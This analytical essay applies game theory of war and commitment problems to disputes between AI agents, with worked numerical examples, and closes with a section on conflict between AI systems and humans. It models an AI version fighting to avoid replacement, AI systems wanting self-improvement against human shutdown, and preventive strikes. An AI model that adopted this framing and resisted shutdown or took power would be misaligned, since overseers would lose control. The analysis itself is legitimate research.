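B accepts 40 once its revised estimate falls to 0.5, which requires giving the simulator's estimate a weight of one third. If the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, the right weight depends on the squares of the typical errors. B should therefore accept the verdict even if the simulator's typical error is 1.4 times B's. If B started at 0.65, the weight would have to be 0.6, and the simulator's typical error could be at most about 0.8 times B's.

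An agent that overrates its own judgement will reject verdicts it should accept. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models tend to be overconfident even when they are factually wrong. B should therefore check how accurate its past forecasts were before deciding how much weight to give its own estimate.

### Whether rational agents can have different priors

Political scientists disagree about whether two rational sides can keep different beliefs when they have the same information. In *Bargaining and the Nature of War* (2004), Smith and Stam modelled two nations that bargain while they fight. The two nations have different priors about who would win a war fought to a decisive end, as Smith and Stam explain in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"* (2006). In their model, disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. This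 would make sense if it takes a lot of evidence to bring different priors together.

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that different priors explain too little. To them, saying that nations fight because their priors differ is close to saying that nations fight because they like to. Fey and Ramsay prefer to assume that both sides started from the same prior and then learned different things, counting education, culture and military experience as information.

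They also show that a common prior allows more disagreement than Smith and Stam supposed. In one example, the world has six equally likely states, and A would win a war in states 1 and 2. The true state is 2. A has narrowed the possibilities to states 2, 5 and 6, and B to states 2, 3 and 5, so both put A's chance of winning at one third. Both then learn that the state isn't 3. A had already ruled that out and stays at one third, but B now puts A's chance at one half. They now disagree, although both are rational, started with the same prior and learned the same true fact.

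If A and B share a prior, and each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows its own, and so on, the estimates must be equal. So if B still puts its chance at 0.55 after a long and honest exchange, and A still puts B's chance at 0.4, missing information is no longer a good explanation. Either their priors differ, or one of them is reasoning badly or lying.

Fey and Ramsay ask what a prior could represent if it didn't come from experience. An AI agent's prior may partly reflect arbitrary choices in its design or training, so two agents could start with different priors. But an agent that knows its optimism is an accident of training has little reason to trust it over its rival's pessimism, which makes the difference a weak reason to fight.

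B can refuse alone, so the finding in *Mutual Optimism and War* that optimism on both sides can't cause a war doesn't apply here. *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Cause of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) argues that the finding depends on two implausible assumptions, and that relaxing either one allows war when the sides are optimistic enough.

### Experiments with coin flips

Economists have tested whether people will let chance settle a dispute they could fight over. In the first experiment, reported in *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014), 180 people played 30 rounds in pairs, competing for a prize of 100. Each player could spend money to raise their chance of winning, and neither got that money back. Some pairs could first agree to toss a fair coin for the prize instead, and the result was binding.

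When the two players were fairly evenly matched, the stronger one would in theory win 60% of fights but expect only 36 after its spending. The coin toss was worth 50, so both players should have chosen it, but they fought in 40% of rounds. When the stronger player could expect to win 80% of fights, fighting was worth 64 to it, so it should always have refused the coin, but those pairs fought only 63% of the time. The coin increased what was left of the prize after spending by 69% for the fairly even pairs and 39% for the less even pairs. A coin weighted 80–20 would have given the stronger player in the less even pairs a reason to agree, and a simulator in effect offers such a coin.

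Binding offers don't guarantee agreement either. In *Side-payments and the costs of conflict* (Kimbrough and Sheremeta, 2013), one player could pay the other to avoid a fight. This reduced fighting, but 30% of the players who received a binding offer rejected it. An agent trained on human behaviour might also reject a share it finds insulting, even if it believes the verdict.

In the experiment closest to B's situation, either player could reject the result of the coin toss and fight. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2013), in *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, had 198 people each play 30 rounds with the same, equally strong partner. A loser who accepted the result got nothing, while fighting was worth about 25, so a loser who cared only about money should always have rejected it.

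| | Toss imposed | Toss optional and free | Toss optional, costing each player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Losers who refused it | 42% | 39% | 22% |
| Rounds without a fight | 54% | 41% | 20% |

Most losers kept to the result, especially those who had paid to take part. Kimbrough and colleagues think that paying signals a willingness to cooperate, and that people who plan to refuse are less likely to pay. But the fee kept most pairs from using the coin, so pairs fought more overall. An entry fee would help A judge whether B means to comply, but it could easily prevent the simulation.

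These rates probably overstate how often the loser would accept the result in a single large dispute between AI agents. The players met the same partner every round, so a loser could hope to win the next toss and have their partner accept. The researchers left the last round out of their analysis because behaviour changed near the end. The prize was also only a dollar. However, a loser who accepted the toss got nothing, whereas B gets 40 from the split, which is more than it expects from fighting if it believes the verdict.

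### How governments respond to rulings

Governments sometimes accept rulings that go entirely against them. Libya and Chad fought over the Aouzou Strip, a piece of desert on their border, before asking the International Court of Justice to decide who owned it. In February 1994 the court gave all of it to Chad. Libyan troops still held the strip, but they left within four months while United Nations observers watched.

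Argentina and Chile agreed in 1971 to arbitration over three small islands at the mouth of the Beagle Channel, near the southern tip of South America. The 1977 award gave all three to Chile. Argentina declared it void in January 1978 and was close to invading by the end of that year, when the Pope offered to mediate. Under a 1984 treaty, Chile kept the islands but accepted narrower rights in the surrounding sea. This was another deal that both countries preferred to war, like the shares of 45 to 50 in the example.

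The South China Sea award of 2016 shows what can happen when one side never agrees to the procedure. The Philippines brought the case under a United Nations treaty that both countries had ratified, but China refused to take part. The tribunal found no legal basis for China's claim to historic rights over resources in most of the sea. China rejected the award, and the tribunal could not enforce it. The Philippines could not expect to do better by fighting a much stronger country.

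Legal rulings are only a rough guide to how agents would treat a simulated verdict. A court decides who has the better legal claim, so its ruling may give the stronger side much less than it could take by force. A correct verdict from a simulator gives each side more than its war payoff, so B has less reason to refuse it. But a government that loses in court can accept the ruling without admitting that it is weak, whereas B would have to accept a public judgement that it would probably lose a fight.

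### Appeals and reruns

An appeal is the natural remedy when B has new information. A and B have to agree on the rules for appeals before the first run, because afterwards each will want the rules that help it.

If B can demand a new run whenever it dislikes the result, it will keep trying. Suppose they simulate a war once and give everything to the winner, and B has a 0.4 probability of winning. Allowing B one rerun after a loss raises that probability to 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, and allowing two raises it to 0.78. Splitting the stake according to the verdict reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a verdict's random error is typically 0.05, B gains about 4 units on average by choosing the best of three runs.

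A and B could prevent this with the following rules:

1. Each side gets one appeal, before a fixed deadline.
2. An appeal needs a fact that was missing from the first run, or an objection that the side sealed beforehand.
3. If only the random numbers change, the final verdict is the average of all the runs.
4. The new verdict stands even if it is worse for the side that appealed.

B could still hold back a secret weapon and reveal it only if it dislikes the first verdict. To discourage this, A and B can agree that each will seal a full list of anything it has left out, and open the whole list if it appeals. But a side can use the time an appeal takes to arm itself, and each extra verdict reveals more about the other side's secrets.

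### Deposits

Each side could hand over a deposit before the simulation and forfeit it if it refuses the verdict. If B puts its chance of winning a fight at 0.55, a deposit of 5 lowers its payoff from refusing and fighting from 45 to 40, which is just enough to make it accept. At 0.65, the deposit has to be 15. Deposits therefore loosen the limits on what voluntary agreements can achieve.

A smaller deposit also makes renegotiation safer. If B loses 5 by refusing, a successful bluff gains it only 2.5, so a 14% risk of a fight is enough to deter bluffing, compared with 43% without a deposit. If B honestly believed the figure was 0.55, it would still be willing to refuse.

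Someone has to hold the deposits, and neither side should be able to seize them in a fight. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) proposes that AI agents use smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold funds and release them when agreed conditions are met. This could work for digital money, but a smart contract can't take over a data centre. It would also need reliable information about whether B had refused.

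The deposit shouldn't go to the other side. If A receives B's deposit of 15, a refusal followed by a fight is worth 50 + 15 = 65 to A, more than the 60 it gets from the settlement. A would want B to refuse and might try to provoke a refusal. Paying the deposit to the simulator's operator would be just as bad, because the operator could profit from an unacceptable verdict. Destroying the deposit may be safest, although that wastes resources.

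Large deposits also make it more profitable to rig the simulator. If B really has a 0.4 chance of winning, it would normally refuse any share below 30. With a deposit of 15 at risk, it would accept a share as low as 15, so a rigged simulation could give A 85 instead of 70. A and B should therefore use large deposits only if they have good evidence that the simulator is accurate and honest.

### A small real trial

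If the two sides disagree about the simulator's assumptions, they could test it with a small real contest. *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev, 2003) treats battlefield results as information that neither side can manipulate, unlike offers and refusals. But a side could manipulate a small trial by sending only its best forces, or by holding back to hide its real methods.

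Trials can also use up more than they save. It takes about 117 contests to tell whether B's chance of winning is 0.4 or 0.55, with a 5% risk of error either way. Suppose each side would lose 10 in the full fight, and each contest uses up a hundredth of that. The contests would then use up 11.7 per side, more than the fight itself.

Testing only the assumption that they disagree about takes far fewer resources. Suppose B says its software attack would work 90% of the time, the simulator's estimate is 5%, and B thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. If the attack fails in a single test, B should put the chance that the simulator's figure is right at about 90%. B may refuse such a test if the attack would be useless once A had seen it.

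Even an honest trial can make a fight more likely. Fey (2015), in *Learning to Fight*, considers a case where only B knows A's chance of winning, which could be anything from 0 to 1, and A makes one final demand. With the running example's costs, A demands 90 and they fight 80% of the time. Now suppose they first hold a skirmish that A wins with the same probability as the war. The results are:

| What A learns | A's demand | Risk of a fight |
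|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 | 80% |
| It loses the skirmish | 70 | 84% |
| It wins the skirmish | 92 | 67% |

After losing, A demands much less, but B is more likely to be strong enough to refuse even that. With these starting beliefs, a loss for A raises the risk of a fight whenever fighting would destroy less than a quarter of the stake. The average risk after a skirmish is still slightly lower, at about 76%. The increase after a loss comes from letting A choose a new demand, so A and B should decide before any trial how each possible result will change the division.

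### Loss of reputation

Other agents may refuse to settle with an agent that has rejected a verdict. This deterrent takes no preparation, but it works only if the agent expects more disputes. Suppose B gains 5 by rejecting the verdict, but loses the chance to settle one similar dispute later, which would save it 10. B will accept the verdict only if it thinks the later dispute is at least 50% likely. In a final conflict over everything it values, B has no reason to worry about its reputation.

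Outsiders may not be able to tell an honest refusal from a bluff, especially if the evidence is secret. If they punish both equally, one agent can damage the other's reputation by getting an unfair verdict that the other has to reject. Publishing the rules of appeal and any sealed objections would help outsiders tell the difference.

Xu suggests that agents could stake their reputations as collateral, with a permanent record of misbehaviour. But under the same proposal, an agent can create its own identity without approval. An agent with a bad record could therefore return under a new name, unless its rivals asked for larger deposits from agents with no record.

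## Keeping the settlement when power shifts

A and B can both accept a correct verdict and still fight later, because the verdict is based on their strength today but the settlement has to last. If they divide the stake 60–40 and A's chance of winning later rises from 0.6 to more than 0.7, A has a reason to break the deal.

B can foresee this, and may attack while it still has a reasonable chance of winning. Political scientists call this preventive war. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein gives the example of Israel, which attacked an Iraqi reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

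### Why the weakening side may attack first

Powell explains preventive war by treating the stake as a stream of income. Suppose the stake yields 10 in every period, and each side values next period's income at 0.9 times this period's. The stream is then worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100. The winner of a fight takes all of it, and each side loses 10 by fighting. B has a 0.4 chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B.

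Both sides know that A's chance will rise to 0.9 next period and stay there.

1. Next period, A will expect 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from fighting, so it won't accept less than 80.
2. That leaves B at most 20, which is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 today.
3. A can also let B have everything the stake yields this period, which is 10.
4. B can therefore get at most 28 from peace. It expects 30 from fighting now, so it fights.

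A expects only 50 from that fight, so it would rather promise B 35 and keep 65. But B knows that A will soon be strong enough to take the money back. If A's chance of winning were going to rise only to 0.8, B could get 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 and peace could hold. Peace could hold as long as A's chance rose no higher than about 0.88.

In general, war follows when the rise in one side's war payoff over a single period is larger than what both sides save by not fighting. Write M for a war payoff today, M′ for the same side's war payoff next period, V for the value of the stake and δ for the discount factor, which is 0.9 here. The condition is

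δM′_A − M_A > V − (M_A + M_B).

With a rise to 0.9, the left side is 0.9 × 80 − 50 = 22, which is more than the right side, 100 − 80 = 20. With a rise to 0.8, the left side is 0.8 × 80 − 50 = 14, which is less than 20. Powell shows that the same mechanism explains wars caused by the advantage of striking first.

A slower shift is less dangerous. If A's chance rose from 0.6 to 0.9 in three equal steps, A could give B the full yield for three periods. B would get 10 + 9 + 8.1 + 0.729 × 20, or about 41.7, well above 30.

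A simulator can't solve this problem by being more accurate, since A and B already agree about everything. Powell thinks some real wars were like this. In the 1930s, Britain made growing concessions while it was unsure what would satisfy Hitler, and as it learned more, it became surer that it would rather fight than meet his demands. Long civil wars are another example. Of the 123 that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, although Fearon observed that after a few years the fighters usually know each other's strength well.

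### How fast the balance between AI agents could shift

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year.

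If A and B improved equally fast, the balance between them might not change, so the danger is that one improves faster than the other. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because AI now helps with the research. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. An agent whose developer had this speed-up could become much more capable than one whose developer didn't.

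For a rough sense of scale, suppose each side's chance of winning is its share of their combined time horizons. Suppose also that A starts with a 0.6 chance of winning and doubles its time horizon every 3.6 months, that a period lasts a year, and that the balance of power stops changing after the first year.

| A's pace compared with B's | A's chance after a year | Can they avoid a fight? |
|---|---|---|
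| 1.1 times | 0.65 | yes, even with a fixed 60–40 split |
| 2 times | 0.83 | yes, if A pays B enough at the start |
| 2.9 times | 0.87 | barely |
| B makes no progress | 0.94 | no |

Real power may shift more slowly than this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations from METR's measurements with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated horizon for tasks that models complete 80% of the time is 33 times the one found at OpenAI and 41 times the one found at Google. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow AI research later, although it hasn't prevented a doubling of the pace so far.

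The trend looks fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, although the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3. An error that changed both sides' horizons by the same factor wouldn't matter here, because only the ratio between them counts.

A and B therefore need to estimate their future strength as well as their present strength, and their forecasts may differ. If A expects its chance of winning to reach 0.8 but B expects A's chance to reach 0.9, B may start a war that A considers pointless. Even specialists have misjudged the pace of AI R&D. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's own team had not expected it to accelerate substantially.

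### When the settlement itself changes the balance

A settlement that hands over computing power or territory also strengthens the side that receives it. Powell's examples of such territory are Czechoslovakia during the Munich crisis and the Golan Heights in 1967.

Suppose A and B dispute all the processors they hold between them, and A holds 60%. If a side's chance of winning equals its share of the processors, the simulation gives A a 0.6 chance and no processors change hands. But suppose instead that A's odds of winning are the square of the ratio between the two forces, as in Lanchester's square law. A's odds are then 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a chance of 0.69. If they divide the processors 69–31 and keep repeating the process, A's share rises from 60% to 69%, then 84%, then 96%. If the processors yield 10 a period, B would get about 5 in total by accepting these divisions and about 21 by fighting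 at the start.

Smaller steps can prevent the war, though not B's decline. Powell describes Fearon's result that two rational sides never fight if small transfers change the odds only slightly. The stronger side keeps asking for a little more, and each demand is just small enough for the weaker side to accept. The risk comes from transfers that make the odds jump, such as giving up a mountain pass. In Powell's version of the model, if fighting would destroy a fifth of the stake, war is guaranteed only if the jump is at least 0.25.

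A and B can avoid much of this problem by transferring things that are less useful in a fight. For example, B could keep a disputed data centre and pay A 60% of the profits.

### Rerunning the simulation on a schedule

If the agents rerun the simulation every period and adjust the shares to match, A has no reason to break the deal, because its new share is always 10 more than it expects from fighting. But B still has a reason to strike first, since it knows that each new simulation will reduce its share.

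The table shows B's total under three versions of this rule. B needs a total of at least 30 to keep the peace. In the first two versions, B gets 4 in the first period, which is its 40% share of the yield.

| How they divide later income | B's total if A rises to 0.8 | B's total if A rises to 0.9 | Highest chance for A at which B keeps the peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the new verdict | 22 | 13 | 0.71 |
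| A gets only enough to stop it from fighting | 31 | 22 | 0.81 |
| Same, and B gets the whole first period's yield | 37 | 28 | 0.88 |

A and B should keep the original shares for as long as possible, adjust them by the minimum when they must, and compensate the weakening side early. Changing the shares to match each new simulation result is a poor rule because it barely extends the peace. A fixed 60–40 split is already safe until A's chance of winning reaches 0.7.

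They also have to rerun the simulation often enough. If A improves twice as fast as B, as in the second row of the earlier table, its chance passes 0.7 after about four and a half months. But reruns give both sides a reason to keep arming.

### Instalments, escrow and guarantors

Paying in instalments protects a side that is paying off a stronger one. Suppose B pays A 60 of the stake at once. A can keep it and then fight for the other 40, and that fight is worth 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14 to A. If B pays 6 a period instead, A would lose the 60 still to come by starting a fight worth only 50. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, prove that a stream of payments can prevent a fight by itself, even if the payments shift the balance of power. This holds if neither side minds risk, but may fail otherwise.

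Instalments are the wrong choice when the side that pays is growing stronger, because it can stop paying later. In the main example, A has to pay B early. A could borrow to pay more than the first period's yield, and an extra 2 would be enough to stop B from attacking. The lender would then bear the risk that a much stronger A might not repay the loan.

A can also put something in escrow with a third party and lose it if A attacks. A small escrow is enough to keep B from starting a preventive war. With 3 in escrow, A's war payoff next period falls from 80 to 77, which leaves 23 for B. Including the first period's yield, B can then get 10 + 0.9 × 23 = 30.7, so it has no reason to attack. Even if A were certain to win next period, an escrow of about 12 would be enough. Keeping the original 60–40 split requires an escrow of at least 20.

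The difficulty is finding something that A can't seize once it is strong. Garfinkel describes smart property, devices whose electronics make their ownership easier to transfer. A could have some of its processors built to need a new key every week from the escrow holder, who would stop sending keys if A attacked. But an agent that could defeat B might also be able to break the lock or take the keys.

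An outside guarantor could promise to help B if A breaks the deal. In the example, B would have no reason to strike first if this help lowered A's future chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.87. To protect the 60–40 split, the help would have to lower it to 0.7. The guarantor has to keep up with A's growth, and B has to believe the guarantor would fight. In 1994, Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The United States and Britain had not promised to defend Ukraine with their own forces, and they did not send forces to defend it.

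### Limits on growth

A and B could agree to limit how strong either may become. Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities and restricting the use of AI to improve AI. In the example, a cap would have to keep A's chance below about 0.88 to prevent B from attacking.

If B could see everything that A was investing in, a formal limit might be unnecessary. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* describes an argument by the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro that military investments take time to pay off, so a rival that sees one begin can attack before it is complete. A would then get 50 from a fight instead of 60 from the settlement, so it would not invest. On this account, investments lead to preventive war only when one side is unsure whether the other is making them.

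Progress in AI is hard to observe from outside, partly because companies keep models stronger than the ones they release. The METR team that assessed Anthropic spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and was still very unsure of the size of the speed-up in progress. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. Rivals would have the same difficulty, since an inspection that shows B how fast A is improving may also show B how to catch up.

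Enforcing a limit may also require staying armed for a long time. Powell quotes a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship.

### A jointly built successor

A and B could give up control of the stake by building a successor agent together. They would transfer their resources to it, and it would give each side an agreed share. The successor could have a combination of both agents' goals or just follow a fixed division. A's later growth would then matter only if A could defeat the successor.

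The handover is risky because whichever agent transfers first is temporarily weaker. If B transferred all of its 100,000 processors at once, A could keep its 150,000 and take over. Instead, each could transfer a tenth of its processors at a time. After B sends its first 10,000, A's chance of beating B rises only from 0.6 to 0.625, so A gains little by stopping there. Halfway through, the successor has 125,000 processors, as many as A and B have left combined.

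This remedy deals with the cause of the problem, since neither side keeps enough power for a shift to matter. It also requires the most trust. Either side might hide a reserve or plant a backdoor in the successor, and if the two sides got the successor's goals wrong, they might no longer be strong enough to correct the mistake.

### Whether AI agents can bind themselves

Some writers on AI conflict expect commitment problems to be easier for AI agents to solve. An agent could let its rival read its code, or rewrite itself so that it could not break a deal. A would want to do this because it can get up to 70 if it convinces B to keep the peace, but only 50 if B attacks.

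The binding doesn't have to be perfect. If A promises B a permanent 40% and keeps its word, B gets 40. If the binding fails, A is strong enough to take everything next period, and B gets only the 4 from the first period. B does better by keeping the peace as long as it thinks the binding has at least a 72% chance of holding.

Theory partly supports the optimists, because programs that can read each other's code can sustain cooperation that would otherwise fail. There is also some evidence that AI agents can learn to use commitments. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025), each agent proposes an action, sees the other proposals, and decides whether to commit. If everyone commits, they all carry out their proposals; otherwise, each agent acts freely. Agents trained this way did better than those trained with several other methods, often by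 making commitments that benefited everyone.

However, the environment in that experiment enforced the commitments, so no agent could break one. The results show that agents can learn to use a commitment device they are given, but A and B would have to build one. Zhu and colleagues also object that methods in which agents reveal their source code may be impractical.

Even if B can read A's code, A could show B a bound copy of itself and keep an unbound copy elsewhere. A's developer could also replace the bound version with a new one, so the commitment would have to cover every later version of A and the people who can change A.

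The version of A in charge may have its own reasons to fight. Powell models a country in which the ruling faction starts a war because victory would help it stay in power, even though the country as a whole would do better by settling. Suppose a fight destroys a fifth of the stake and does no other damage. The version in charge gets 80% of whatever A gains if it stays in charge, and 20% if A's developer replaces it. It expects a 50% chance of staying in charge after a settlement and a 90% chance after a victory.

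- **Settling:** B expects 0.4 × 80 = 32 from fighting, so A can get at most 68. That is worth (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) × 68 = 34 to the version in charge.
- **Fighting:** A's expected gain is 0.6 × 80 = 48, of which the version in charge expects (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) × 48 = 35.5.

It therefore prefers to fight. Reading the code could reveal this motive, but wouldn't remove it.

For now, self-binding is more believable when A also has something to lose. If A has put valuable resources in escrow, B needs much less confidence in A's code.

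### Conflict between AI and humans

Goldstein argues that commitment problems are especially likely between AI systems and humans. The argument concerns AI systems that are roughly as powerful as humans and have goals that conflict with ours. Much stronger systems might lose so little by fighting that they would have no reason to bargain.

Part of the argument is that AI systems could gain power very quickly. Developers keep adding data and computing power, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help improve AI. Humans would then have a reason to attack early, and AI systems that expected this would have a reason to attack even earlier.

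Many of the likely disputes are also about power itself. AI systems might want the right to improve themselves, and humans might want to be able to switch them off. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, because allowing a limited amount allows a limited shift in power. This is less convincing, since a bargain can survive limited shifts. In the example, A's chance can rise from 0.6 to 0.88 in one period without making war unavoidable. The argument is much stronger for sudden jumps in power. These could happen even if measured progress is smooth, for instance if an AI system became just capable enough to find a flaw in a critical defence.

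The other part is about limiting a war once it starts. Human enemies often do this without a formal agreement by stopping at lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. Goldstein illustrates the problem with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war:

| | Other side limits the war | Other side fights a total war |
|---|---|---|
| You limit the war | 0.4 | 0 |
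| You fight a total war | 0.3 | 0.1 |

With these payoffs, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that humans could spare in return for the AIs sparing human ones, and their data centres may be inside human cities. A peace settlement also needs clear terms, so that both sides can tell when one has broken it. A limit on the number of processors is much clearer than a ban on dangerous research.

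Goldstein suggests giving AI systems their own territory, property rights and a role in democratic institutions. These could create clearer boundaries and make peace more valuable to both sides. But territory and property are also sources of power, so granting them quickly could cause the kind of shift that leads to preventive war.
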